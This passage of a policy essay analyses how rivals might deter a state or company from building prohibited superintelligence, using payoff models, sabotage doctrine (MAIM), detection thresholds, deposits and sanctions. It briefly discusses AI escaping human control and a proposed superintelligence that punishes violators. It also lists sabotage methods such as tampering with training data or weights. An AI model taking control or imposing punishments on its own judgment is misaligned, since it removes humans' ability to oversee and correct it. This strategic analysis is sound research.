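*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) outlines their reasoning. Advanced AI would produce new weapons and defences, and beyond some point the leader could keep or widen its lead indefinitely. Many of these writers also expect an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation builds a better one in less time than the last took. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a lead of a few months could then be decisive.

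Even a huge technological lead would not give a country control over a rival that could still destroy its cities. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, therefore treats the ability to undermine nuclear retaliation as a condition for a decisive military advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, suggests that AI could do this by revealing where submarines are hiding, locating mobile missile launchers, or making possible a missile defence that stops any surviving missiles. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of tiny drones disabling the weapons once sensors have found them.

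If these writers are right, a threat to punish a successful crossing is empty. Rivals could punish the violator only while it was still building the system, and would have to discover the project in time.

The threat of a bad reputation would fail too. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that states hold one another to account through repeated dealings, so a broken promise matters only if the others will have later chances to respond. They add that sums that look enormous today might seem trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. Tan wants developers to deposit money that they would forfeit if they released an uncertified system, but concedes that a developer might rationally give up the deposit for dominance.

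### Whether retaliation would survive

In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein doubt that the winner of an AI race would rule the world. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. They argue that nuclear weapons may still deter a country that has it, partly because the weapons are simple. The first ones contained no computers, and missiles can work with 1950s technology. The weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed. To find submarines, better sensors would still have to pick out engine noise in a churning ocean.

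Governments would also adapt. A country that feared an attack on its leaders could authorise more officers to launch, or build a system that fired automatically unless someone regularly told it not to. A desperate government could even threaten to cause a nuclear winter, a collapse of the climate that would harm everyone, by detonating a hidden stockpile on its own territory. No missile defence could stop that. Goldstein and Salib call such measures extraordinarily dangerous.

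The political scientist James Fearon likewise contends, in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he thinks countermeasures could defeat the proposed ways of disarming an enemy, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

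AI could also help the side hiding its weapons. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute suggests that underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine's signature, and that AI could insert false images into an enemy's satellite feed. It predicts that either side's lead would be brief and hard to judge at the time. An attacker that seemed to have found every submarine would have to consider that some might be decoys.

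If the ability to retaliate survives, *d* stays low, at least for the most severe punishment. But nuclear weapons would still be a poor way to punish the crossing itself. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's existence. They think a country that lost the AI race could still deter an invasion of its territory but would lose much of its influence elsewhere. The exception may be an intelligence explosion already under way. Rendall and colleagues think the United States or China might risk nuclear war to stop one.

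If its rivals' arsenals survived, the violator could not conquer their territory, but it could keep its new wealth and military strength. It might also depend less on foreign trade, which would weaken ordinary sanctions. Surviving arsenals therefore reduce the gain from a violation, but they add little to the penalty for one that stops short of an attack.

### Technical obstacles

A decisive advantage may also be unlikely because the leader would need so many things to go right. Patell and Guest cite forthcoming work by Coates that reaches this conclusion by examining the technical conditions. The leader would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, and a few surviving warheads might prevent that.

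Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether anyone could get far enough ahead. In *Against racing to AGI* they imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. The leader would therefore need a large lead, and they give several reasons why this would be hard to achieve:

- Rivals can steal a model's weights, and AI companies cannot yet protect them from the best-equipped states.
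- Rivals can train their own models on the leader's outputs, which is cheaper than making the original advance.
- Factories and robots may improve more slowly than software, which would delay new weapons.
- Rivals might sabotage or attack a project that seemed close to success.

An intelligence explosion could overcome some of these obstacles by quickly widening the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems, and if it did lose control, no country would have the advantage.

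These doubts strengthen the case for ordinary sanctions, because the punisher would probably survive to impose them and the gain from crossing would be smaller than advocates of racing suppose. But if rivals can steal a copy of a prohibited model, one crossing may leave several countries with it.

Nobody can test by experiment whether crossing would give a decisive advantage, but a government could decide to cross without knowing. In the earlier example, deterrence fails once the violator believes it has about a one in three chance of disabling the punisher. Critics therefore need to do more than show that the chance of a decisive advantage is below one half to establish that sanctions would work.

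Rivals may not know when the danger has arrived either. In 1949 filters on American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet nuclear test, but some officials still refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb. The Modern War Institute essay predicts that there will be no equivalent evidence for the first superintelligence. A punisher that waited for proof might no longer be able to act.

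### When holding back is also a loss

The argument so far assumes that the violator is choosing between crossing and a secure peace. It may instead expect a rival to cross first. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes one advocate of racing who expresses this fear by saying, "There's no mutually assured destruction. They win and you lose."

If *r* is the chance that a rival crosses first, and *R* is the violator's loss if that happens, the expected penalty has to exceed *G* + *rR*. This assumes that crossing first would remove the danger completely. In the earlier example, with no chance of disabling the punisher, the expected penalty was 72 and the gain was 50. If the violator would lose 100 from defeat by a rival, deterrence fails once it thinks *r* is above 22 percent.

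Raising the penalty for both sides would help, because it would also make the rival less likely to cross. But a penalty that falls on only one side could make matters worse. For example, if sanctions would hurt China more than the United States, China might obey the prohibition and still expect the United States to break it.

The fear can also affect governments and companies that sincerely want to avoid a catastrophe. Tan describes a developer that thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's. Suppose it believes its own system would have a 50 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and the rival's a 60 percent chance, and it values its loss from a catastrophe at 1,000. Going first then reduces its expected loss by 100, from 600 to 500. The worse the catastrophe, the stronger its reason to hurry, even though the rival may also think its own safety work is better.

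A government can reduce *R* by convincing its rivals that it would not use a lead to destroy them. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could make public commitments to respect other countries' sovereignty and write the same limit into the rules its AI models follow. They caution that an aggressive government would have reason to make the same promises until it was strong enough to break them, and that a peaceful government might change its mind or lose office. But rivals are also unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States would get one, and Patell and Guest argue that partial reassurance might therefore be enough.

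### Japan in 1941

Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 although its government expected severe punishment. In July of that year, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice ended oil sales. Japan had been buying about 80 percent of its oil from the United States, and the Japanese navy had enough for roughly two years, or less if it had to fight.

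Japanese leaders knew how strong the United States was. Its economy was about five times as large as Japan's. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned the prime minister in 1940 that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. In the summer of 1941 a Japanese government institute simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose.

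The alternative also looked like defeat. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from China, where it had been fighting since 1937 and had lost well over 100,000 soldiers. If Japan refused and waited, its oil would run out. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, compared the country to a patient who would slowly decline without an operation and might survive a dangerous one.

Japan also tried to delay its punishment by crippling the American fleet for long enough to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies and fortify the western Pacific. Its leaders hoped the United States would then accept a compromise, particularly if Germany won in Europe. The attack on 7 December sank or damaged eight battleships but missed the fuel stores and the aircraft carriers, which were at sea. By 1945 about three million Japanese people had died in the wars their leaders began.

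Some historians think Japan's leaders made a calculated choice between two terrible options, as Sagan argued in 1988. Others emphasise a failure of government, in which the army would not give up China, the navy would not admit that it could not win, and nobody was willing to stop the preparations. Historians also disagree about the embargo. Some believe officials enforced the freeze more strictly than President Roosevelt had intended, and others believe he knew and approved.

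On the first reading, the embargo undermined the threat of war, because Japan was already suffering much of the loss it might have feared and could end it only by accepting a different one. On the second, even a well-designed threat might have failed, since no one in Tokyo was weighing the country's interests as a whole. AI sanctions could fail for either reason. A government steadily losing access to chips may decide that its chances will never be better, and a divided government may not respond to penalties at all.

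The comparison has limits. Japan's leaders had a fairly good idea of what American industry could do to them, whereas nobody knows what superintelligence could do. A government that fears falling behind in AI can also quietly continue its research, so it may not face as sharp a choice as Japan did with its limited oil reserves.

### Crossings that could destroy their author

Japan's leaders feared what their enemy would do, but a developer of superintelligence might also have to fear the system it built. If that system escaped human control, it could kill or disempower the people who built it along with everyone else, even if no court or army acted to punish them.

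The danger of losing control deters only leaders who believe in it. Suppose crossing is worth 50 to a leader who regards losing control as a loss of 1,000. If the leader sees a 10 percent chance of losing control, the expected loss is 100, and the leader has reason to hold back without any sanction. At 0.1 percent, the expected loss is 1, and the danger makes almost no difference. Sanctions matter most for leaders whose estimates fall in between. At 3 percent, the expected loss is 30, so an expected penalty of just over 20 would be enough to deter the leader.

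Sceptics can still fear sanctions, but only if a punisher survives to impose them. The hardest violator to deter is therefore one who expects to control a system that can disable every rival. Deterrence may fail if even one such actor exists. Rendall and colleagues warn of the "unilateralist's curse", in which several actors can each take a dangerous step and the least cautious one decides for everyone.

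Leaders who believe in the danger may still take the risk if they fear a rival more. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and suggests that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control rather than fall behind.

Tan explains why even the risk of a very large catastrophe might not restrain rival countries. Suppose two countries could each release a system with an even chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each of them 1,000. If there is no catastrophe, the first to release it wins 100 and the other gets nothing. Releasing the system costs 10. The first country can expect to lose 460 and the second 500, so each would rather go first than let the other do so. If the catastrophe cost 10,000, the expected losses would be 4,960 and 5,000. The difference is still 40, because the catastrophe hurts both countries equally whoever causes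 it. In this respect it is like a punisher who is as likely to punish the innocent as the guilty.

The argument assumes that the other country will release its system anyway. If neither country released its system, neither would lose anything. In the example, a country that holds back can expect to lose 500 multiplied by the chance that its rival goes ahead, so holding back is better unless that chance is above 92 percent. If the loss from the catastrophe were 10,000, the chance would have to be above 99 percent for release to be better. A greater shared danger gives countries more reason to hold back, as long as they have some hope that their rivals will too.

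In Tan's model of a race that has already begun, even a limited AI disaster would not slow the racers, because the prize for winning would be unchanged. But such a disaster could change their minds about how dangerous the systems are, or about whether a rival still wants to race. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and that talk of a race could push it into one.

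### How strong enforcement would have to be

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, calculate when breaking an AI agreement would pay. They give the agreement a value of 1 and treat both defeat and catastrophe as worth 0. If one side cheats, the other finds out and starts racing too. Cheating is unattractive when

*W* × (1 − *c*) × *v* < 1

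where *W* is the value of winning the race, *c* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *v* is the chance that the cheater wins if it does not. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, a country should cheat only if it has at least a 74 percent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think inspectors could probably detect cheating early enough to prevent such a large advantage. If winning is worth 2, however, a 56 percent chance is enough.

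In this model, the other side can respond to cheating only by racing as well, which Iklé called restoration. A sanction would add to the cheater's expected loss, but the victim might not be able to impose it. Suppose that winning is worth 2, the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent and the cheater otherwise has an 80 percent chance of winning. Cheating then has an expected value of 1.44, which is 0.44 more than complying. If only a victorious rival could punish the cheater, the sanction would apply in just 18 percent of cases, so it would have to take away more than 2.4 to deter cheating. That is over twice the value of everything the agreement gave the cheater, and far more than a country that had lost the race would have left to lose.

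A loss of 0.44 would be enough if rivals could impose the sanction as soon as they discovered the violation, whatever happened later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small breaches. A minor breach, such as a few weeks of unauthorised training, could matter greatly if it gave the cheater a growing lead. But a government may hesitate to impose severe sanctions for a small breach, especially when the evidence is uncertain.

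Their answer is that countries may want to win less than this suggests. They use a series of payoff tables for two countries, each of which can race or hold back. The numbers rank the outcomes and are not meant as measurements:

| Assumptions | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
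| A decisive advantage is also doubtful | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation also brings benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries race. The last row is a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. There, a country that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared dangers to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

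If the numbers in the last row are taken literally, a country should hold back when it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival will hold back too. A penalty of 0.5 for racing would lower that threshold to one in six. A sanction far smaller than the prize could therefore help, because it would only have to reassure each side that the other will hold back. In the first row, a country that was sure its rival would race would hold back only if the penalty were more than 2.

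Even in the last row, it is still a stable outcome for both countries to race, since neither wants to stop alone. Cooperation also requires both to see the payoffs this way. A government confident that it could control superintelligence and use it to dominate the world would still prefer winning to cooperating, however frightened its rivals were.

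## Stopping the attempt and fixing the penalty in advance

Rivals may be able to wreck a government's superintelligence project while it is under way, even if they could do nothing once it succeeded. They can also set the penalty in advance and appoint someone who will impose it, so that punishment depends less on whether the survivors still want it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for acting early is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang. If one country tried to build AI that could dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project before it was complete. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed itself.

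Rivals would start covertly. Spies would find out what the developers were doing, and hackers or blackmailed employees could tamper with the training data or the weights so that the finished model performed badly. If this was not enough, rivals could openly attack the cooling systems or power plants that serve the data centres, and then bomb the data centres themselves. The last step would be to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

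Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a government could hardly protect such a project. Missiles can reach any data centre above ground. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build, cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and be open to sabotage throughout construction. They conclude that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep the situation from leading to war, they want governments to explain in advance which projects would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and admit inspectors.

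Despite its name, MAIM deters mainly by denial, using sabotage to stop the attempt, whereas nuclear retaliation deters by punishment. Only the threat to attack other targets, at the top of MAIM's escalation ladder, is punishment.

Denial alone has to be very reliable to deter. Suppose a project costs 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If a government expects sabotage to stop the project half the time, its expected return is 50, still well above the cost. It has reason to give up only if the chance of successful sabotage is above 90 percent. If its rivals would also impose a penalty of 50 whenever they stopped the project, a chance above 60 percent would be enough.

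Sabotage can still stop a project, however, when the threat of it fails to deter. If rivals have an 80 percent chance of stopping the project, a government that ignores their threat will probably end up without the model, whereas one that ignores the threat of sanctions still gets it.

### MIRI's seven conditions

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds difficulties with all of them:

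| Condition | Difficulty for MAIM |
|---|---|
| Nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line | A line at fully automated AI research may leave too little time to respond |
| The defender can monitor the line | Foreign governments would have to judge capabilities that developers themselves struggle to predict |
| The defender can communicate the line clearly | AI takes over research by degrees, so there is no obvious point at which to object |
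| The defender has a credible capability to act | Sabotage would probably delay a project without stopping it |
| The defender has a credible will to act | Open attacks could start a wider conflict |
| The cost exceeds the possible gain | A delay is a small price for world dominance |
| The other side responds to costs and benefits | Fear, ambition or domestic politics could lead it to accept extreme risks |

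Sabotage may only delay an AI project, because developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In exercises where players represented the American and Chinese governments, the two sides often sabotaged each other, and both continued developing AI, but more slowly. Neither sabotage nor even missile strikes had halted AI development in any game the essayist had seen, though the essayist had seen only a limited number.

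The threat of delay is weak. To a government that discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a prize worth 100 today is still worth about 91 if it arrives a year late. The loss is much larger if a rival finishes first, but this is less likely when both sides are slowing each other down.

MIRI therefore expects that a government relying on MAIM would also have to threaten broader punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. It would then face the usual problems of punishment. Its rival might not believe the threat, and carrying it out could start a war.

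A government would also find it difficult to know when to act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections, but MIRI points out that without inspections a government may not know when to carry out the threat. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes.

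MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to see and to stop than automated research. But the world would have to wait longer for some of the benefits of advanced AI.

### The dispute over sabotage

Researchers at RAND doubt that the threat is believable at all. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats objections that he and two colleagues made earlier. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's country without using nuclear weapons. Their intelligence would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and a country that reached superintelligence before an attack could prevent the attack. Each side would watch the other with growing suspicion, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

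Mazarr also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Missile submarines made the Cold War safer because they made a first strike futile, whereas MAIM requires AI projects to remain vulnerable to one. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and protect those projects in case the promise fails. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience.

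Resilience would reduce the temptation to attack on a false alarm, but hiding and dispersing data centres would also make a prohibited project harder to find. This worries Mazarr less because he expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, with no single moment when one country could dominate the others. If he is wrong, his strategy would protect the most dangerous violator.

Wildeford and Delaney also question the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible in time to respond, and easy to trace. The weapons needed to retaliate would probably survive the attack and reach their targets. Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all this. They find each of these features missing or uncertain for AI.

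They add that a government can deter the saboteurs. In 2018 the United States declared that it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and so decide not to sabotage an American project.

Secret sabotage is safer for the saboteur. In the collection from Perry World House, the political scientist Karl Mueller notes that threats to punish attacks on AI projects work poorly when the victim cannot tell who was responsible. But secrecy also weakens sabotage as a warning, because developers who mistake it for a software fault will fix the fault and continue, and those who suspect sabotage may blame the wrong country.

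In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the critics are judging MAIM as if it were retaliation. Sabotage comes before the dangerous system exists, so nobody has to survive or trace an attack by it. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Red lines can be somewhat vague, they argue, since no country has tested how large a cyberattack on American infrastructure would bring a nuclear response. They expect automated research to need months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They blame the danger of war mainly on the race itself, which would tempt frightened governments to attack whether or not anyone had planned for it.

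The RAND researchers had also objected that a government loses about as much by giving up an AI programme as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because the government would have to divert money from research to protection. In the earlier example, spending another 20 on protection would lower the chance of sabotage needed for deterrence from 90 to 70 percent. But if the protection works, sabotage is also less likely to succeed.

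The reply on attribution is convincing but incomplete. A saboteur does not need to trace an attack, but it does need to know which projects are dangerous. If it often sabotages permitted projects by mistake, its rivals gain little by avoiding prohibited ones.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that any arrangement like MAIM will probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms will eventually let developers build the same system with less computing power. Their rivals will then have less to find and attack.

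### How much detection is enough

A November 2026 model puts numbers on the time available. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two countries that agree to pause AI development, one of them six months behind the other. Either could secretly continue, which Gan calls a breakout. The value of each outcome to a country is:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
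| It breaks out and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival breaks out | 0.6 |

Gan assumed the inputs behind these values. Survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth 4. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both race. Pausing lowers a country's payoff by 0.2 and developing AI lowers it by 0.8. Gan says there is no evidence for choosing the values of survival and control, so the results illustrate how an agreement might work and are not forecasts.

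If a country discovers a breakout in time, it resumes its own development, and the cheater gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. With *s* as the chance of timely detection, cheating and complying are equally attractive when

3.2 × (1 − *s*) + 1.0 × *s* = 2.5

This gives *s* = 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent. A higher chance makes compliance the better choice.

A threat strong enough to deter a calculating government may do little to stop one that tries anyway. At the 32 percent detection threshold, a breakout still succeeds 68 percent of the time. Each country would pay for more monitoring only up to the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, which would buy a detection chance of about 49 percent at the start of the pause. Cutting the success rate to 10 percent would cost about three and a half times as much.

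Resuming the race is what Iklé called restoration, which he expected to deter little. It works here because the cheater values the agreement more than the race, and so loses 1.5 when the agreement ends. If the cheater valued the two equally, only certain detection would remove the incentive to cheat.

Most of that 1.5 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe, so the threat works poorly on a government that does not believe in the risk. If a country put the chance of catastrophe at zero in every outcome and kept Gan's other assumptions, complying would be worth 2.8 to it, a successful breakout 4.2 and a race 2.2. Its rival would then need a 70 percent chance of timely detection to deter it.

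The other country must also prefer racing to waiting once it discovers the breakout. In Gan's example, racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting 0.6, so its threat to resume racing is credible. Compared with waiting, racing recovers a share of control worth 1.2, after allowing for the chance of catastrophe, but the extra development and danger reduce its payoff by 0.8.

The more dangerous a race would be, the less credible a threat to resume it can become. In another of Gan's scenarios, racing from the start of the pause would carry an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. The leading country would rather wait than race, so no amount of monitoring could deter its rival. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research has made racing less dangerous.

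Gan assumes that if a breakout is discovered after the time to respond has passed, the cheater keeps its 3.2 and nobody can punish it. This assumption suits a breakout that gives the cheater a decisive advantage, but it is too pessimistic for one that only produces a useful AI model. Suppose sanctions after a late discovery reduced a successful cheater's payoff by an average of 0.4, to 2.8. The chance of timely detection needed for deterrence would then fall from 32 to about 17 percent. Sanctions that reduced the payoff by more than 0.7 on average would deter the breakout without any timely detection.

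Gan also leaves out false findings. If a country that complied still faced a 10 percent chance that a false accusation would start a race, compliance would be worth only 2.35, and inspectors would need a 39 percent chance of catching a real breakout in time.

The time available to respond to a breakout shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing. A follower that broke out at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but after two years of compliance it would need fewer than six. The countries would therefore have to monitor each other ever more closely, and after about 19 months the burden of monitoring would outweigh the agreement's value to them. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a breakout, this would happen after about 11 months. Preparing the response in advance could therefore keep the agreement going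 for eight months longer.

### Deposits

A company or government could deposit money when it joined an agreement and forfeit it for a breach, much like the bond an AI system might post. The punisher would already hold the money, so it would not have to collect it from an unwilling violator. The violator would lose the deposit for the breach itself, before anyone suffered harm, which is the kind of penalty Shavell recommends for rare disasters.

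Hostile governments have used a similar arrangement. Under the 1981 agreement that ended the Tehran hostage crisis, $1 billion of Iran's money went into an account with a subsidiary of the Dutch central bank, to pay Americans who won claims against Iran before an international tribunal. Iran promised to add money whenever the balance fell below $500 million. The account paid many claims even though the two governments had no diplomatic relations. But in the 1990s Iran let the balance fall below that level, and the United States could not easily make Iran pay.

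If a developer deposited $10 billion and faced a 70 percent chance of losing it for a violation, the deposit would deter any violation worth less than $7 billion. Interest on the deposit would keep the cost to an honest company low. Small developers might be unable to raise that much money, which would keep out some careful companies as well as some reckless ones.

A wrongful forfeiture is easy to correct, because a court can return the money with interest. Bias is a greater danger, because a government that could keep its rival's deposit would have a reason to find the rival guilty. An independent tribunal should therefore decide whether a breach occurred, and the money should go to someone with no stake in the dispute. Taking a deposit is also less likely to provoke a war than bombing a data centre.

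The penalty should grow with the seriousness of the breach, since a developer that had already lost its whole deposit for a small breach might go on to commit a larger one. For example, a developer could lose a tenth of its deposit for concealing a training run and all of it for releasing a prohibited model. But no practical deposit would stop a government that expected to dominate the world by breaking the agreement.

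### Automatic sanctions

Automatic sanctions take effect unless a vote stops them. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included this procedure, known as snapback. If another party complained of a serious breach, the earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution. Iran's allies on the Council therefore could not use a veto to stop the old sanctions from returning, although they could veto new ones.

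Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. China and Russia could not block the sanctions but refused to recognise them. By then Iran had enriched uranium to 60 percent, far above the agreed limit of 3.67 percent, so the threat of sanctions had not kept it in compliance.

One reason is that Iran was already under a penalty it had not earned. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran complied. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In 2020 the United States tried to start the snapback itself, but most of the Council said it had no right to do so because it had left the agreement. An AI agreement would need to settle in advance who may start sanctions and on what evidence.

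Automatic sanctions make errors more dangerous because nobody has to decide that the evidence is good enough. A monitoring system with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year would have about a 40 percent chance of at least one in ten years. Governments could limit the damage by starting with measures that are easy to reverse. For example, cloud companies could suspend service to the suspect and suppliers could hold back new chips for 30 days while inspectors investigated. Heavier sanctions would follow unless a majority voted against them.

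Automatic sabotage would be much riskier than an automatic trade ban. A government can lift a ban imposed by mistake, but it cannot undo a missile strike, and the other side might strike back before anyone explained the error. Automatic nuclear retaliation carries the same risks on a far greater scale. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests joint off-switches that would let several states halt a project together. These could stop a project quickly without destroying anything, but only at sites that inspectors already knew about.

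Even automatic sanctions depend on governments continuing to want them. Congress weakened the automatic American sanctions on India and Pakistan within months. An international agreement is harder to amend than a national law, but a powerful member can still ignore it.

### Several independent punishers

A violator may hope that one government will lose interest or trade its silence for a favour. It is less likely to escape if several can punish it separately. The table assumes that each punisher has a 60 percent chance of acting against a violator and a 5 percent chance of wrongly acting against someone innocent, that they judge independently, and that the penalty is the same however many of them act:

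| Rule | Violator punished | Innocent punished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One punisher decides | 60% | 5% | 55 points |
| Any one of three can punish | 94% | 14% | 79 points |
| Two of three must agree | 65% | 1% | 64 points |

Deterrence depends on the difference, so it is strongest when any one of the three can act. That rule suits a suspension of chip sales, which a mistaken government can quickly end. For sanctions that could start a wider conflict, requiring two to agree would be safer. This would punish an innocent country much less often and still deter better than leaving the decision to one punisher.

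Real punishers are rarely so independent. If all three relied on American intelligence, they would tend to make the same mistakes. Each might also leave the burden of acting to the others. Or each might impose its full penalty, making the total far larger than anyone had planned, so they would need to agree on a maximum total in advance. A violator would have to disable all of them to escape punishment, but a system able to disable one major power might be able to disable the others too.

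Companies could punish violators too. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also wrote for the Perry World House collection, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. It would enforce common standards that make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, and companies that didn't meet them would be excluded from lucrative markets. An agreement that prohibited certain models could use the same penalty. Other companies would gain customers by excluding a violator, so they would have a reason to enforce the rule even after public anger had faded. They would also have a reason to accuse a successful competitor falsely, so they should not judge the evidence themselves.

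### Taking away the profits

Governments could also make a violation less valuable by agreeing in advance that nobody in their countries may buy services from a prohibited model or use products developed with it. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, tried to take similar gains from the photo company Everalbum by making it delete facial recognition algorithms it had built from users' photos without proper consent. Since nobody can verify that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, barring the model from the market may be more reliable than ordering its deletion.

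A prohibited model might be worth 100 to its developer, with 80 of that coming from foreign sales. If the chance of punishment were even, a sanction would have to exceed 200 to deter the violation. If foreign markets were also certain to be closed to the model, the developer would gain only 20, and a sanction of just over 40 would be enough.

A ban on sales carries little risk of escalation, and a government that imposed one by mistake could lift it. But violators could disguise the source of their gains. A developer might use the prohibited model to train a smaller one that looked legal, or to make discoveries and sell those instead. If governments widened the ban to prevent this, it would also hit more companies that had done nothing wrong. The ban would also do nothing to a government that wanted the model for its army.

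### A superintelligence as the punisher

All these arrangements can fail against a violator powerful enough to ignore courts and markets. In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (October 2026), the AI policy researcher David Manheim proposes a punisher that would exist only if the violation succeeded. He suggests that a future superintelligence could punish the people who broke an agreement by building it, or could refuse to reward them. He wants governments, companies and the public to declare beforehand that anyone who breaks such an agreement should lose more than they gain.

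The declaration would tell future AI systems that they should try to enforce whatever rules on AI people had widely accepted, but it would not set any rules itself. If enough people discussed it publicly, it would probably end up in the text developers train their models on, and a violator would find it hard to keep its AI system from learning about the declaration.

The proposal answers the problem of survival because a more successful violation creates a more capable punisher. It also doesn't require anyone to build a monitoring system or risk a war. But the threat works only if the violator expects the system to carry it out. If a successful violation is worth 50 and the system's punishment would leave the violator with a loss of 100, the threat deters only a violator who thinks the chance of that punishment is more than one in three.

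Manheim acknowledges that this chance depends on the system's values. A superintelligence that cared about fairness might enforce the agreement, but one that only obeyed its developer would not. Manheim argues that building a system indifferent to commitments would be self-defeating, because its creators could not trust it either. That argument is less persuasive for a government that believes it can make a system loyal to the government and indifferent to everyone else. Such a government would try to train the system to ignore the declaration, and the system could know about the declaration without wanting to follow it.

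Like the survivors of a nuclear attack, even a well-meaning superintelligence might see no point in punishing anyone afterwards. It might still enforce the agreement because it valued keeping promises, or to discourage other violations.

Errors could be very hard to correct. The violator might lie to the system about who had broken the agreement, or the system might punish an entire country for a decision made by a few officials. If people disagreed about what the agreement meant, the system's interpretation would prevail. Refusing to give violators special power or wealth would be safer than harming them, and might be enough to deter people who would break the agreement to get those things.
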